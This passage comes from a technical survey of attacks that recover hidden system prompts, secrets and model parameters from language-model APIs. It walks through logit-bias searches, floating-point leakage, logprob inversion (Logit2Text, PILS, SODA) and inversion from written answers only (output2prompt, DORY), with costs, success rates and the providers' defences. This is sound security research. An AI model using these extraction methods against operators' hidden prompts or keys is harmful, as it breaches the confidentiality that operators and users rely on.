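| Top five logprobs | Four tokens and a reference | 0.25 | 25,000 | 23.0 |
| Top five logprobs | Five tokens, no reference | 0.64 | 64,000 | 11.5 |
| Top logprob only | Bias of −1 on one token | 1.0 | 100,000 | 6.1 |
| Chosen token only | Binary search, one token at a time | 10.0 | 1,000,000 | 7.2 |
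| Chosen token only | Search on many tokens at once | 3.7 | 370,000 | 18.0 |

Hiding the logprobs thus makes the best attack about 15 times more expensive, but doesn't prevent it.

Finlayson and colleagues' estimates come to about 10 cents for 20,000 calls and $4 for 800,000, but their procedure uses single-token prompts. Carlini and colleagues counted about nine tokens in each minimal request to gpt-3.5-turbo, including those the service adds. A hidden system prompt of 1,000 tokens would make each request about 100 times longer. If the provider charged the attacker for those tokens at the same rate, the 20,000-call attack would cost about $10 per position.

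An attacker who wants the probabilities at many positions can avoid most of these calls. The matrix $W$ turns a hidden state of perhaps $d = 4{,}096$ entries into 100,000 logits, so all possible logit vectors lie in a $d$-dimensional subspace, which Finlayson and colleagues call the model's image. Once the attacker has $d$ linearly independent logit vectors, every new vector is a weighted combination of them, and about $d$ of its entries are enough to find the weights and compute the rest. At five tokens per call, each new vector takes about 800 calls instead of 20,000.

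The preparation takes about 82 million calls, at an estimated cost of $410. But an attacker only has to do it once for each model and can use any prompts, because a hidden prompt changes the hidden state but not $W$. Attackers can also share the result. For the same reason, an inverter can work from a few thousand logprobs instead of the full list.

Outsiders can also use the image to notice a change in a hidden prompt. If the logits for a fixed query change while the image stays the same, the provider has either altered the hidden prompt or retrained some part of the model other than $W$.

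### Attacks on production models and the providers' response

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested their methods on five of its models that were available on 1 January 2024. They aimed to steal part of the model, not to recover prompts. They collected logit vectors for many inputs and counted how many were linearly independent, which gives the size of the hidden state. They found that it had 1,024 entries in ada, 2,048 in babbage and 1,536 in babbage-002.

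They also recovered the whole matrix $W$ for ada and babbage, at a cost of $4 and $12, but only up to an unknown linear transformation, because many different pairs of matrix and hidden state produce the same logits. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, they found the size of the hidden state for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed both sizes and asked them not to publish the values. They estimated that recovering the matrices would cost another $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do it.

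Finlayson and colleagues independently collected nearly 6,000 complete probability distributions from gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024. Their data suggested a hidden state of 4,600 to 4,650 entries. They guessed that the true size was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would have inflated the count. The collection matters more than the guess for recovering hidden strings, because it shows that an outsider could obtain thousands of the distributions an inverter needs from a widely used commercial model.

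In September 2023, OpenAI removed one shortcut when it stopped returning logprobs for tokens in the user's own prompt. In March 2024, it stopped the logit bias from affecting the list of top logprobs, so an attacker could no longer use the bias to bring a token into the list and then correct its logprob for the bias. Hayase and colleagues noted that binary search still worked in May 2024, at a much higher cost. Google also changed its interface in response to Carlini and colleagues, who do not describe the change in detail.

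Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on the search being inefficient. They considered this weak protection because an attacker who already has the image needs to run the search for only about 4,096 tokens. That takes about 110,000 calls at 27 steps per token, or about 41,000 at the ten requests per token that Carlini and colleagues measured.

Removing the logit bias would be more effective. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. However, developers use the setting to block unwanted words and to force answers into a fixed format. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would still let developers block words. If the interface returned no logprobs, an attacker could still forbid the top token to see which comes second, but would learn only the order of the tokens, not the differences between their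 logits. Carlini and colleagues also discuss adding noise to the logits, which makes the model less useful, and limiting the number of biased requests for each prompt, which requires the provider to track all users' queries. They warn that other settings, such as an unrestricted temperature, might also leak logits.

### Access in late 2026

It is unclear from the published attacks which models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic offer logprobs or a logit bias in late 2026. Results from early 2024 are a poor guide, because OpenAI changed its interface twice between September 2023 and March 2024. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) cites documentation for logit bias that was still online on 1 October 2026 at OpenRouter, the reseller that Zheng and colleagues used for their extraction study. OpenRouter passes requests on to many providers, so a parameter in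 its documentation may not work with every model.

Logit bias is also available in open-source software that companies can use to serve models on their own machines. Chen and Gong sent biased requests to three such programs, vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, and all three accepted them. An operator who gives outside users direct access to such a server may be exposing the setting unintentionally. The operator can easily check by adding a large bias to an unlikely token and seeing whether it becomes the answer, then requesting logprobs and seeing whether the bias has changed them.

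The attacker also needs a request that contains someone else's hidden prompt and accepts a bias. A customer on a chat website can send only text, so they cannot set a bias. A programmer who calls a model directly can set one, but usually writes the system prompt too. The attack therefore applies mainly to services that add hidden instructions to programmers' requests and pass other settings, including the bias, on to the model.

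### The constant that logprobs hide

All of these methods recover differences between logits. Adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor which token wins after a given bias, so in exact arithmetic the attacker can't learn that number. In October 2026, Chen and Gong showed that rounding in real computers can reveal it, even if the interface returns only the chosen token.

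A computer stores a number using a limited number of binary digits, so it can represent only certain values. In the common 32-bit format, the representable values just below 32 are about 0.0000019 apart, and those just above 32 are twice as far apart. In Chen and Gong's example, one model gives two tokens logits of 30 and 28, while another gives them 29.875 and 27.875. Both gaps are 2, so the probabilities are identical. The attacker adds 2 to the first token's logit and about 4.0000014 to the second's, which should make the second logit higher by 0.0000014 in either model.

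In the first model, the biased logits are 32 and 32.0000014. The second logit rounds down to 32 because the next representable value is further away. The two logits are then tied, and in this example the software breaks the tie by choosing the first token. In the second model, the biased logits are 31.875 and 31.8750014. Representable values are closer together in this range, so the second logit rounds up to 31.8750019 and the software chooses the second token. The different outputs let the attacker distinguish the two models, even though their probabilities are exactly the same.

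The full attack recovers two logits exactly in at most 52 requests. The first request finds the top token, and the second suppresses it to reveal another. A binary search of up to 23 requests then narrows the difference between their logits to two neighbouring values, and three more requests determine which value is correct and which token wins ties. The attacker then compares the tokens near a point where the spacing doubles, as in the example. The answers follow a pattern that repeats every four steps. Three requests find the position within the pattern, and up to 21 more find the logit.

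This limit depends on the server computing the same logits every time, rounding each addition in the standard way, choosing the highest-scoring token and always resolving ties in the same order. The attacker must also know a range that contains the logit. Chen and Gong picked one range for each model using separate test inputs, then tried the attack on 704 inputs across 11 open models. It recovered the logit in all 504 cases where the logit fell within the range. Of the other 200, it got 103 wrong and left 97 unresolved.

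A version that tries two ranges and changes tokens when necessary succeeded on all 128 inputs for the small model Qwen3-0.6B on each of the three serving programs, taking 118.5 calls on average. For GPT-Neo, the search covered 34 ranges and took 2,428 calls on average.

Chen and Gong ran these tests on their own machines under fixed conditions. A busy commercial service may not compute the same logits each time, because the result can depend on how many requests it processes together. When Chen and Gong raised this number from one to four on two small models, 15 of 16 recovered pairs changed. They also found a simple defense: subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding any bias. In their test, this removed all 2,578 cases in which the chosen token had revealed a difference in the constant, while subtracting it after adding the bias removed none.

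The constant probably does not help an attacker recover a prompt if they already have the full logprobs. It depends on the input, so it could in principle carry information about hidden text, but it comes from the same hidden state as the logprobs, and the logprobs are usually enough to determine that state.

Chen and Gong's own data support this. On a tiny model with a vocabulary of 512 tokens, they learned to calculate the average logit from the differences between logits. On 64 new inputs, the typical error was less than one millionth, compared with about 1 for guessing the same average every time. So for this model, the average logit gives an attacker almost no information beyond what the logprobs already provide.

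The only inversion experiment that bears on this question is indirect. Morris and colleagues trained one small inverter on logprobs and another on raw logits, which include the constant. The raw-logit inverter did worse, with a BLEU score of 29.9 against 38.5. Raw logits contain everything that logprobs do, so the drop presumably means they are harder to learn from, and it doesn't prove that the constant is useless. An attacker without the full logprobs might gain something from the constant, but would probably gain more by using the requests to get relative logits for more tokens. At 3.7 requests per token, 52 requests would cover about 14 tokens.

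## How is hidden text reconstructed from token probabilities?

A language model uses its token probabilities only to choose the next token, but these probabilities depend on the whole input. In an example from Morris and colleagues, the input contains a statement that Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa, followed by a question about who painted it. After a correction for how common each token is, most of the highest-scoring next tokens are pieces of Leonardo's name. "Vincent", "Madonna", "Renaissance" and "Newton" appear further down the list. The model would almost never answer with these words, but together they reveal the topic of the question.

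Words from much earlier in the input also leave traces. Morris and colleagues took 100 Wikipedia paragraphs, replaced one word near the beginning of each with a synonym, and compared the distributions that Llama-2 7B produced at later positions. One of their measures was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution $p$ for the original text and the distribution $q$ for the altered text:

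$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

When one word in the earlier text is changed, the divergence between the original and new token probabilities can fall almost to zero as more text follows that word. The divergence multiplies each token's contribution by its probability, so it barely registers changes among unlikely tokens, where much of the information about earlier words remains. When each probability was stored as a 16-bit number and the differing bits were counted, the difference persisted.

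A next-token probability distribution is large enough to encode a hidden prompt. Specifying a prompt of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes at most 958 bits, while storing 32,000 probabilities at 16 bits each takes 512,000 bits. But the probabilities have no obvious relation to the words in the prompt, so the attacker needs a program to decode them.

### Logit2Text

Morris and colleagues trained such a program, which later papers call Logit2Text. They collected 2.33 million instructions from public datasets, ran the target model on each one, and recorded the 32,000 probabilities it assigned to possible next tokens. Each training pair consists of an instruction and its probabilities. More than three quarters of the instructions came from one collection, LaMini, where they average about 21 words.

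Their inverter is a 222-million-parameter version of T5, a language model with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads a sequence of vectors, and the decoder uses the encoder's output to write up to 64 tokens of text, one at a time. T5 normally receives one vector of 768 numbers for each token. Morris and colleagues take the logarithms of the 32,000 probabilities and, to match this format, split the list into 42 pieces of 768, filling up the last piece with zeros. A small neural network transforms each piece, and T5 reads the 42 results as if they were the tokens of a sentence. In a reduced version of the experiment, compressing the list into a much smaller vector instead lowered the BLEU score from 38.5 to 4.1.

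The decoder learns to estimate $P(x \mid v)$, the probability of a prompt $x$ given the distribution $v$. This estimate combines the evidence in $v$ with what the decoder has learned about which prompts are common. When $v$ is consistent with several prompts, the decoder favors the more common ones.

On unseen prompts from the same datasets, Logit2Text recovered 27% exactly from Llama 2 7B, with a token F1 of 78, and 23% from the chat version, with a token F1 of 76. Exact match was lower on other kinds of prompts. For coding tasks, it was 11% with the base model and 8% with the chat model. For prompts that Anthropic had collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant, it was between 6% and 7% with both models. The inverter's outputs for these last prompts were also too long, averaging 39.5 tokens when the true prompts averaged 17.9.

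Larger inverters did better. In the reduced experiment, an inverter with 738 million parameters scored 24% higher on BLEU than one with 60 million. The size of the target model made almost no difference. The scores for four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to about 1.6 billion parameters, were within one BLEU point of each other.

### Why a few thousand logprobs are enough

Logit2Text uses only the distribution for the first token of the answer. Later tokens may reveal other parts of the prompt, but each additional step would add another 32,000 numbers to the inverter's input. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called PILS ("prompt inversion from logprob sequences"), which shrinks each distribution without losing information.

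PILS relies on the fact that the model computes all of its logits from one hidden state $h$ with $d$ entries. If $w_i$ is the row of the matrix $W$ for token $i$, the token's logprob at temperature 1 is

$$\log p_i = w_i \cdot h - \log \sum_{j=1}^{|V|} e^{w_j \cdot h}$$

The first term is linear in $h$, which means it is a weighted sum of the entries of $h$. The second is not, but it is the same for every token. Subtracting the logprob of a fixed reference token $r$ therefore removes it:

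$$y_i = \log p_i - \log p_r = (w_i - w_r) \cdot h$$

Statisticians call this the additive log-ratio transform. It also cancels the constant that Chen and Gong recovered from rounding errors.

Each log-ratio $y_i$ is now a weighted sum of the $d$ entries of $h$, and the weights are the same for every prompt. With $d$ tokens besides the reference, the attacker has $d$ equations in $d$ unknowns:

$$y = A h$$

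The rows of $A$ are the differences $w_i - w_r$. If $A$ is invertible, $y$ contains the same information as $h$, and every other token's logprob can be computed from it. The attacker therefore needs only $d+1$ logprobs. For Llama 2 7B, where $d$ is 4,096, the attacker needs 4,097 logprobs instead of 32,000.

For example, suppose a toy model has two hidden dimensions and four tokens, with hidden state $h = (1, -0.5)$ and token 4 as the reference.

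| Token | Row of $W$ | Logit | Probability | Logprob | Log-ratio to token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 1.5 | 16.7% | −1.789 | 1.0 |
| 2 | (1, 3) | −0.5 | 2.3% | −3.789 | −1.0 |
| 3 | (3, 0) | 3.0 | 74.9% | −0.289 | 2.5 |
| 4 | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 6.1% | −2.789 | 0 |

Subtracting the reference row (1, 1) from the rows of tokens 1 and 2 leaves (1, 0) and (0, 2), so

$$\begin{pmatrix} y_1 \\ y_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} h_1 \\ h_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

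An attacker who knows $W$ can solve this for the hidden state: $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = -0.5$. Token 3 adds nothing new, although it is the most probable. Its row minus the reference row is (2, −1), which gives

$$y_3 = 2h_1 - h_2 = 2y_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}y_2 = 2.5$$

This is the value in the table. The three logprobs of tokens 1, 2 and 4 were enough to determine the fourth.

An attacker who does not know $W$ cannot solve for $h$, but still has the pair (1, −1). This pair is the hidden state in different coordinates, and the change of coordinates is the same for every prompt. The attacker can train an inverter just as well on these coordinates as on the original ones, so the attack does not require the model's weights.

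A poor choice of tokens can make part of $h$ impossible to recover. If token 2 had the row (3, 1), its difference from the reference would be (2, 0). Then $y_2$ would always be twice $y_1$, and the attacker would learn nothing about $h_2$. Some tokens in real vocabularies have nearly dependent rows, and Nazir and colleagues got better results from $d+100$ random tokens than from the first $d$ in the vocabulary. Still, almost any set of $d$ tokens works in practice, according to a shorter account of the same research, *Stealing Secret Prompts With 3× Accuracy* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025).

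This seems to contradict an earlier result. When Morris and colleagues gave their inverter only the 10,000 most probable tokens, the BLEU score fell from 38.5 to 30.7, even though 10,000 logprobs are far more than $d+1$. With only the top 1,000, which hold 98% of the probability on average, the score fell to 21.4. The likely explanation is that the most probable tokens differ between prompts, so the inverter received different coordinates each time, whereas PILS always uses the same tokens.

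The algebra also suggests that changing the temperature is a weak defence. A temperature of $\tau$ divides each log-ratio by $\tau$, so an attacker who knows $\tau$ and has accurate logprobs can undo the change by multiplying by $\tau$. Morris and colleagues did find their inverter worked best at temperature 1 and did worse at higher or lower settings.

### Adding more of the answer

To use PILS, the attacker runs the model at temperature zero and records the logprobs of the same $d+100$ tokens at every step of its answer. The attacker then subtracts the reference from these logprobs to get one vector per step. A small neural network maps the vectors to T5's input size, the encoder processes them in order, and the decoder generates a reconstruction of the prompt.

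Nazir and colleagues trained their inverters on the instructions that Morris and colleagues had collected. Training took about a week on four GPUs. The compressed vectors for 2 million answers of 16 tokens each took up more than 500 gigabytes, and the full distributions would have needed nearly eight times as much space.

The extra steps help because an answer tends to repeat or paraphrase the question. When the hidden prompt was "Tell me about a time you felt afraid", Llama 2 Chat replied that it was just an AI without personal experiences or emotions, including fear. PILS could recover most of the prompt after a few steps, but it could recover "afraid" only when the answer reached "fear".

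Shorter vectors also reduce the number of logprobs an attacker has to extract from an API. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, one full distribution has 100,277 logprobs, while PILS needs about 4,600 per step. PILS can therefore use 21 steps and still need fewer logprobs than Logit2Text needs for one. Carlini and colleagues measured 3.7 requests per token for an interface that returns only the chosen token. At that rate, one PILS step would take about 17,000 requests.

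Later steps are harder in practice because a logit bias that changes one token of the answer can change everything after it. The attacker therefore needs some way to hold the earlier part of the answer fixed. Nazir and colleagues did not have this problem because they ran open models on their own machines.

### How much PILS recovers

The table shows the percentage of prompts recovered exactly from Llama 2 Chat. It includes output2prompt, an inverter that uses only written answers. For Logit2Text, it shows the version that Morris and colleagues had tuned for this model.

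| Method | Steps in training / test | Unseen instructions | Coding tasks | Anthropic's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit2Text | 1 / 1 | 23.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| output2prompt | Written answers | 21.1 | 16.9 | 1.2 |
| PILS | 1 / 1 | 24.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| PILS | 16 / 16 | 40.5 | 23.4 | 6.6 |
| PILS | 16 / 32 | 45.4 | 56.7 | 9.9 |
| PILS | 32 / 32 | 47.0 | 59.6 | 11.9 |
| PILS | 32 / 64 | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |

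The best version of PILS recovered 51% of prompts exactly on instructions similar to the training data, compared with 23% for Logit2Text. On coding tasks, which were not in the training data, it recovered 60%, compared with 17% for output2prompt, the best earlier method. PILS had a token F1 of 89 on the instructions and 93 on the coding tasks.

With a single step, PILS did about as well as Logit2Text on the instructions. Compression therefore doesn't improve recovery much by itself, and the large gains come from the additional steps that compression makes practical.

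An inverter trained on 16 steps also improved when tested with 32. It improved most on coding tasks, where exact match rose from 23% to 57%. One of these tasks was "Write a Python script to find the average of numbers stored in an array." Llama 2 Chat began its answer with "Sure!" and then restated the task, offering a simple script "that finds the average of numbers stored in an array". If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the first 16 steps end just before "an array", so the inverter would have to guess the end of the prompt. With 32 steps, it receives the whole restatement. Many answers to coding tasks probably also begin by restating the task.

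Nazir and colleagues suggest that T5 can handle the longer sequences because it learned to process them in its original training. T5 also represents positions relative to each other, so it has no separate weights for the 17th step that would have gone unused in training. The gains eventually level off, and inverters trained on one step did not improve at all.

PILS did worse on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. With 16 steps in training and 32 in the test, it recovered 33% of the instructions, 22% of the coding tasks and 5% of Anthropic's prompts, compared with 45%, 57% and 10% for Llama 2 Chat. Nazir and colleagues think Llama 3's more extensive safety and instruction training makes inversion harder. This may be true, but they also trained the Llama 3 inverter for 50 passes through the data instead of 100, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the target model's training.

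For base models, which have had no chat training, it can be easier to ask the model for the hidden text. The best of 20 handwritten requests recovered 62% of coding tasks and 65% of Anthropic's prompts from Llama 2 7B, while PILS recovered 48% and 35%. Morris and colleagues picked the best request after seeing the results, so a real attacker might do somewhat worse. Base models often repeat their input word for word, so a request only has to trigger this repetition.

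### Using an inverter on another model

An inverter is trained on the probabilities of one particular model. Morris and colleagues tested theirs on larger versions of the same model without further training. On the instructions, its token F1 fell from 78 on the 7B base model to 55 on the 13B model and 53 on the 70B model. On the chat versions, it fell from 76 to 44 and 43. Morris and colleagues say the inverter transfers "reasonably well", while Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, call the transfer poor. At an F1 of 43, a reconstruction may still suggest the topic, but an attacker couldn't rely on the wording.

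Logit2Text can be transferred only to models with the same vocabulary, because each position in its input stands for a particular token. Nazir and colleagues got around this by using the tokens that two vocabularies share. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B have 24,184 tokens in common, and even GPT-4o shares 13,324 with Llama 2. The attacker takes the new model's logprobs for the shared tokens, $\ell$, and looks for a Llama 2 hidden state $x$ that would produce similar values:

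$$\min_x \; \lVert W_{\text{shared}}\, x - \ell \rVert^2$$

Here $W_{\text{shared}}$ contains the rows of Llama 2's matrix for the shared tokens. The attacker then uses $x$ to compute the log-ratios for the tokens in the inverter's vocabulary.

The conversion works in principle, but the reconstructions were poor. The table gives token F1 for inverters trained on Llama 2 7B Chat, with output2prompt again for comparison.

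| Target | Method | Unseen instructions | Coding tasks | Anthropic's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Logit2Text | 43.6 | 37.3 | 32.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | PILS, 16 steps | 47.4 | 48.0 | 23.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | PILS, 16 steps | 37.7 | 43.1 | 19.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | output2prompt | 61.0 | 69.9 | 35.9 |

On the model it was trained for, the same PILS inverter had scored 84 on the instructions. Nazir and colleagues suspect that it learns features specific to that model. This fits the synonym experiment, in which the probabilities of very unlikely tokens held much of the trace of earlier words. Two models may have the same likely next words but rank thousands of unlikely ones differently. An inverter that reads only text gets less detail and must rely on patterns that other models share.

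Poor transfer makes closed models much more expensive to attack. An attacker can generate millions of training pairs locally if the weights are public, but has to collect every pair through the API if the model is closed. Collecting 4,600 logprobs for each of two million prompts, at 3.7 requests per logprob, would take 34 billion requests for a single step. At the price per call that Finlayson and colleagues estimated in 2024, this would cost about $170,000, or more with longer prompts. Fewer prompts might be enough, but none of these experiments shows how many an attacker needs.

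### System prompts

Neither method's best results are for system prompts, the target that matters most to operators. Nazir and colleagues tested PILS on two collections of system prompts, one of role descriptions for ChatGPT and one from OpenAI's GPT Store, where users publish customised assistants. The inverter that had recovered 51% of instructions from Llama 2 Chat had a token F1 of 38 on the role descriptions and 34 on the GPT Store prompts, with BLEU scores of 8 and 11 respectively.

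These scores mean the inverter got few phrases right. Common words such as "you" and "the" account for part of any F1 score. In Morris and colleagues' reduced experiment, an inverter that received only the highest probability still scored 17, though on shorter prompts. PILS did better than output2prompt, which scored 25 and 32 on the same model, but neither would give a competitor a usable copy of a system prompt.

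Nazir and colleagues attribute the low scores to the target chat model's training, which discourages it from revealing system messages. When the model avoids discussing its instructions, its answer contains less information that the inverter can use.

However, the inverter's training probably explains part of the difference. When Nazir and colleagues trained it further on 50 system prompts from each collection, its F1 rose from 38 to 51 on the role descriptions and from 34 to 44 on the GPT Store prompts. The target model was unchanged, so this improvement can only have come from training the inverter on more suitable examples. The researchers believe that training on a large and varied collection of real system prompts would greatly improve the results.

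The choice of question may also have lowered the scores. PILS received the answer to one question, "Who are you?", while output2prompt used four requests that asked for 64 sentences about the assistant, its uses and its differences from ChatGPT. An answer to "Who are you?" might mention an assistant's role but not its detailed rules. The test sets were also small, with 103 role descriptions and 29 prompts from the GPT Store.

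Asking the model directly for its hidden prompt is a stronger alternative than these papers suggest. In Morris and colleagues' test, none of the 20 handwritten requests recovered any prompt exactly from Llama 2 Chat. But exact match counts an answer as a failure if the model adds a polite opening sentence, and the hidden prompts came with an instruction not to reveal them. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito allowed extra text around the prompt and gave the model no such instruction, and they recovered 95% of prompts from the 70B version.

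### Random strings

Neither Morris and colleagues nor Nazir and colleagues tested random strings. The closest evidence is an experiment in which Morris and colleagues inserted personal details into ordinary prompts and counted how often Logit2Text recovered them. It recovered 76% to 87% of countries, depending on the model and the source of the details, but only 3% to 6% of first names and 1% to 2% of last names. Logit2Text reconstructed a question about how much someone called Qahtani would spend on bread as one about Sally buying candy and chips. In another prompt, it replaced the year 1889 with the number 123.

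An inverter trained on language might detect that a prompt contains a random key, but it would probably output a different key, because nothing in its training makes one random string more likely than another.

Training the inverter on random strings does not solve the problem. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) trained a small T5 inverter on 400,000 random sequences of up to ten tokens. The target was TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories. From one complete set of logits, the inverter recovered 3.9% of new sequences exactly. It placed 4.0% of tokens correctly on average, so it got almost no tokens right in the sequences it did not fully recover. PILS would probably not have done much better on this test, since its advantage disappears when it has only one step.

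The logits did contain the information, though. Skapars and colleagues also built a search method, SODA, which recovered 79.5% of the same random sequences. SODA starts with a blend of all possible tokens at each position and runs the target model on it. It then calculates how to adjust the blend to bring the resulting logits closer to the observed ones. In each round, it picks the token with the most weight at each position and stops if this sequence reproduces the observed logits. In tests with logits from a complete distribution, SODA never accepted a wrong sequence.

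SODA needs the model's weights and the length of the hidden input. If the length is unknown, it has to run a separate search for each possible length. It also becomes much less reliable as the input grows. The table shows the percentage of random sequences that SODA recovered exactly.

| Target | 2 tokens | 4 tokens | 6 tokens | 8 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 100.0 | 99.4 | 95.9 | 66.0 | 13.6 |
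| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 100.0 | 98.9 | 71.4 | 10.6 | 0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion parameters | 99.6 | 74.1 | 14.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Natural language was easier for SODA too, but the difference was smaller than for the trained inverters. It recovered 88% of Reddit comments and 96% of children's stories of the same lengths. It can also work from much less information than Logit2Text. Given the top five logits at each of 25 output positions, SODA recovered 86% of random inputs of up to three tokens, compared with 20% given the top five at a single position.

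Secrets inside longer texts were much harder to recover. Skapars and colleagues tried SODA on texts of 15 to 24 tokens that contained invented personal data. It recovered no text in full and only 139 of about 20,000 private tokens, nine of them from passwords. The trained inverter recovered four.

All of these tests treat the whole input as unknown, but a random key usually sits inside a longer prompt. An attacker who knows the rest of that prompt, and has a copy of the model and accurate logprobs from the target, can simply insert each possible key and compare the resulting logprobs with the target's. A four-digit code would take at most 10,000 runs, which is easy. Seven random capital letters would take up to 8 billion, so the attacker would need a method like SODA to narrow the search.

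## How much can be reconstructed from written answers alone?

An attacker who sees only written answers can collect several answers to the same hidden prompt and compare them. In one example, the hidden prompt asked Llama 2 Chat which of three energy sources is nonrenewable. All three sampled answers named coal, and one referred to "the options given", which reveals that the question was multiple choice. Answers can also mislead the attacker. Another answer called coal option D, although the list had only three items and no letters.

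In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) trained an inverter, output2prompt, to combine such clues. The attacker asks only ordinary questions, so a filter that looks for extraction requests has nothing to detect. The method can work even on a service that limits users to a fixed list of questions.

### How output2prompt works

Output2prompt uses the same version of T5 as Logit2Text, but it reads 64 written answers instead of a list of probabilities. A standard encoder compares every token with every other, which makes about 16.8 million pairs for 64 answers of 64 tokens each. Output2prompt encodes each answer separately, which reduces the number to 262,144, and its decoder then reads all the encodings together. This saves a lot of memory but slightly lowers accuracy, with exact match on Llama 2 Chat falling from 25% to 21%.

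Training took four hours on one GPU and used 30,000 prompts from the collection that Morris and colleagues had assembled, whereas Logit2Text needed 2.33 million. But each prompt requires 64 answers, so the attacker still has to collect 1.92 million answers.

In every row of the table except those for GPT-3.5 and Gemma, the inverter was trained on answers from the target model. In those rows, it was trained only on answers from Llama 2 Chat. ShareGPT is a website where people post their conversations with ChatGPT, and Unnatural Instructions is a collection of tasks written by a language model.

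| Test prompts | Target | Exact match (%) | Token F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen instructions | Llama 2 7B | 41.0 | 83.8 | 67.7 |
| Unseen instructions | Llama 2 7B Chat | 21.1 | 79.5 | 56.8 |
| Unseen instructions | GPT-3.5 | 9.0 | 61.5 | 33.4 |
| Unseen instructions | Gemma 2B | 6.1 | 57.7 | 31.0 |
| Unnatural Instructions | Llama 2 7B Chat | Near 0 | 36.0 | 4.4 |
| ShareGPT | Llama 2 7B Chat | Near 0 | 29.5 | 2.5 |

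For prompts similar to those used in training, written answers are a surprisingly good substitute for probabilities. Output2prompt, which uses only written answers, clearly beat the probability-based Logit2Text on the Llama 2 base model, where Logit2Text recovered 28.5% of prompts exactly. PILS, which also uses probabilities, did better than either on the chat model. But output2prompt could exactly recover almost none of the prompts in collections it had not been trained on.

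More answers help only up to a point. Increasing the number from 64 to 256 raised the BLEU score by only 0.9. The answers also have to differ from one another, so Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov sampled them at a temperature of 1.5. Lowering the temperature to 1 reduced BLEU from 56.9 to 45.0. Chat website users usually cannot choose the temperature.

A separate inverter for system prompts was trained on 25,000 examples that GPT-3.5 had written from the names and descriptions of real GPT Store assistants. On unseen synthetic prompts, it had a token F1 of 74 and a BLEU score of 37. On 29 real GPT Store prompts, the scores were 38 and 6, and further training on 50 real prompts did not improve them. The synthetic prompts all came from one model and began with the same two words, so the inverter could score well partly by learning their style. Without further training, it had BLEU scores from 13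 to 37 on synthetic prompts when given answers from four other models, including GPT-4.

### The right meaning in the wrong words

One of the real prompts belonged to GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Output2prompt recovered the assistant's name, its purpose and several of its tasks, such as explaining code and generating tests. But it left out the instructions to follow Microsoft's content policies, keep answers short and impersonal, and plan in pseudocode before writing code. It also added a claim that the assistant had learned from a vast number of code repositories. A competitor could use this reconstruction to build a similar product, but not to learn Copilot's actual rules.

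The inverter also tends to produce prompts of the length it was trained on. Its reconstructions averaged 173 tokens when the true prompts averaged 108, and 204 tokens when the true prompts averaged 433. It evidently pads short prompts and condenses long ones, and an attacker can't tell from a reconstruction which it has done.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov argue that cloning an application does not require the exact wording of its prompt, and they prefer to measure similarity of meaning. Their cosine similarity was 98 out of 100 for synthetic system prompts. However, as with direct extraction, this score can stay high even when reconstruction fails. It was still 84 for the ShareGPT prompts, where BLEU was only 2.5.

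They also asked GPT-4o whether the true and reconstructed prompts were likely to produce similar answers. It answered yes for 99% of synthetic system prompts and 66% of real GPT Store prompts. This measure is unreliable too. On a collection of role descriptions, further training raised the token F1 from 29 to 48 but lowered the share of yes answers from 77% to 55%.

### Working with less data

*Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) describes a method that needs only five answers and no training. It uses a language model to propose prompts and a genetic algorithm to improve them. Suhail and colleagues later tested the method on 100 ShareGPT prompts, and its BLEU score was only 2.4.

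Gao, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *DORY*, also avoid training, but their attacker needs slightly more than text: the probability of each token in the answer. They define the uncertainty of token $y_i$ as

$$u_i = -\log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

where $x$ is the hidden prompt. A token with a probability of 0.9 has an uncertainty of about 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.3 has an uncertainty of about 1.20. Across the models they tested, tokens that also occurred in the prompt had 40% to 61% lower uncertainty than the others. This gives the attacker a way to guess which words of the answer came from the prompt.

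DORY first has a language model draft a prompt from the answer, with a few solved examples as a guide. DORY then picks out a key sentence of the answer and keeps as hints the tokens whose uncertainty is below the average for the whole answer. Next, it runs the draft prompt through the target model and extracts hints from the new answer in the same way. A hint that appears only in the new answer suggests that the draft contains something the true prompt does not. The language model uses all of this to write the final prompt.

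Gao and colleagues tested DORY on GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B Chat and ChatGLM2-6B, with 10,000 prompts from each of three collections. The BLEU-1 scores, which count only single-word matches, ranged from 25 to 58. For GPT-3.5 on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, DORY raised BLEU-1 from 28 to 43 compared with guessing from the text and examples alone. But ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that the two prompts share in order, stayed at about 48. DORY had probably removed wrong words from the guess without finding many more of the right ones. It did better on mathematical prompts, raising BLEU-1 from 24 to 49 and ROUGE-L from 53 to 60.

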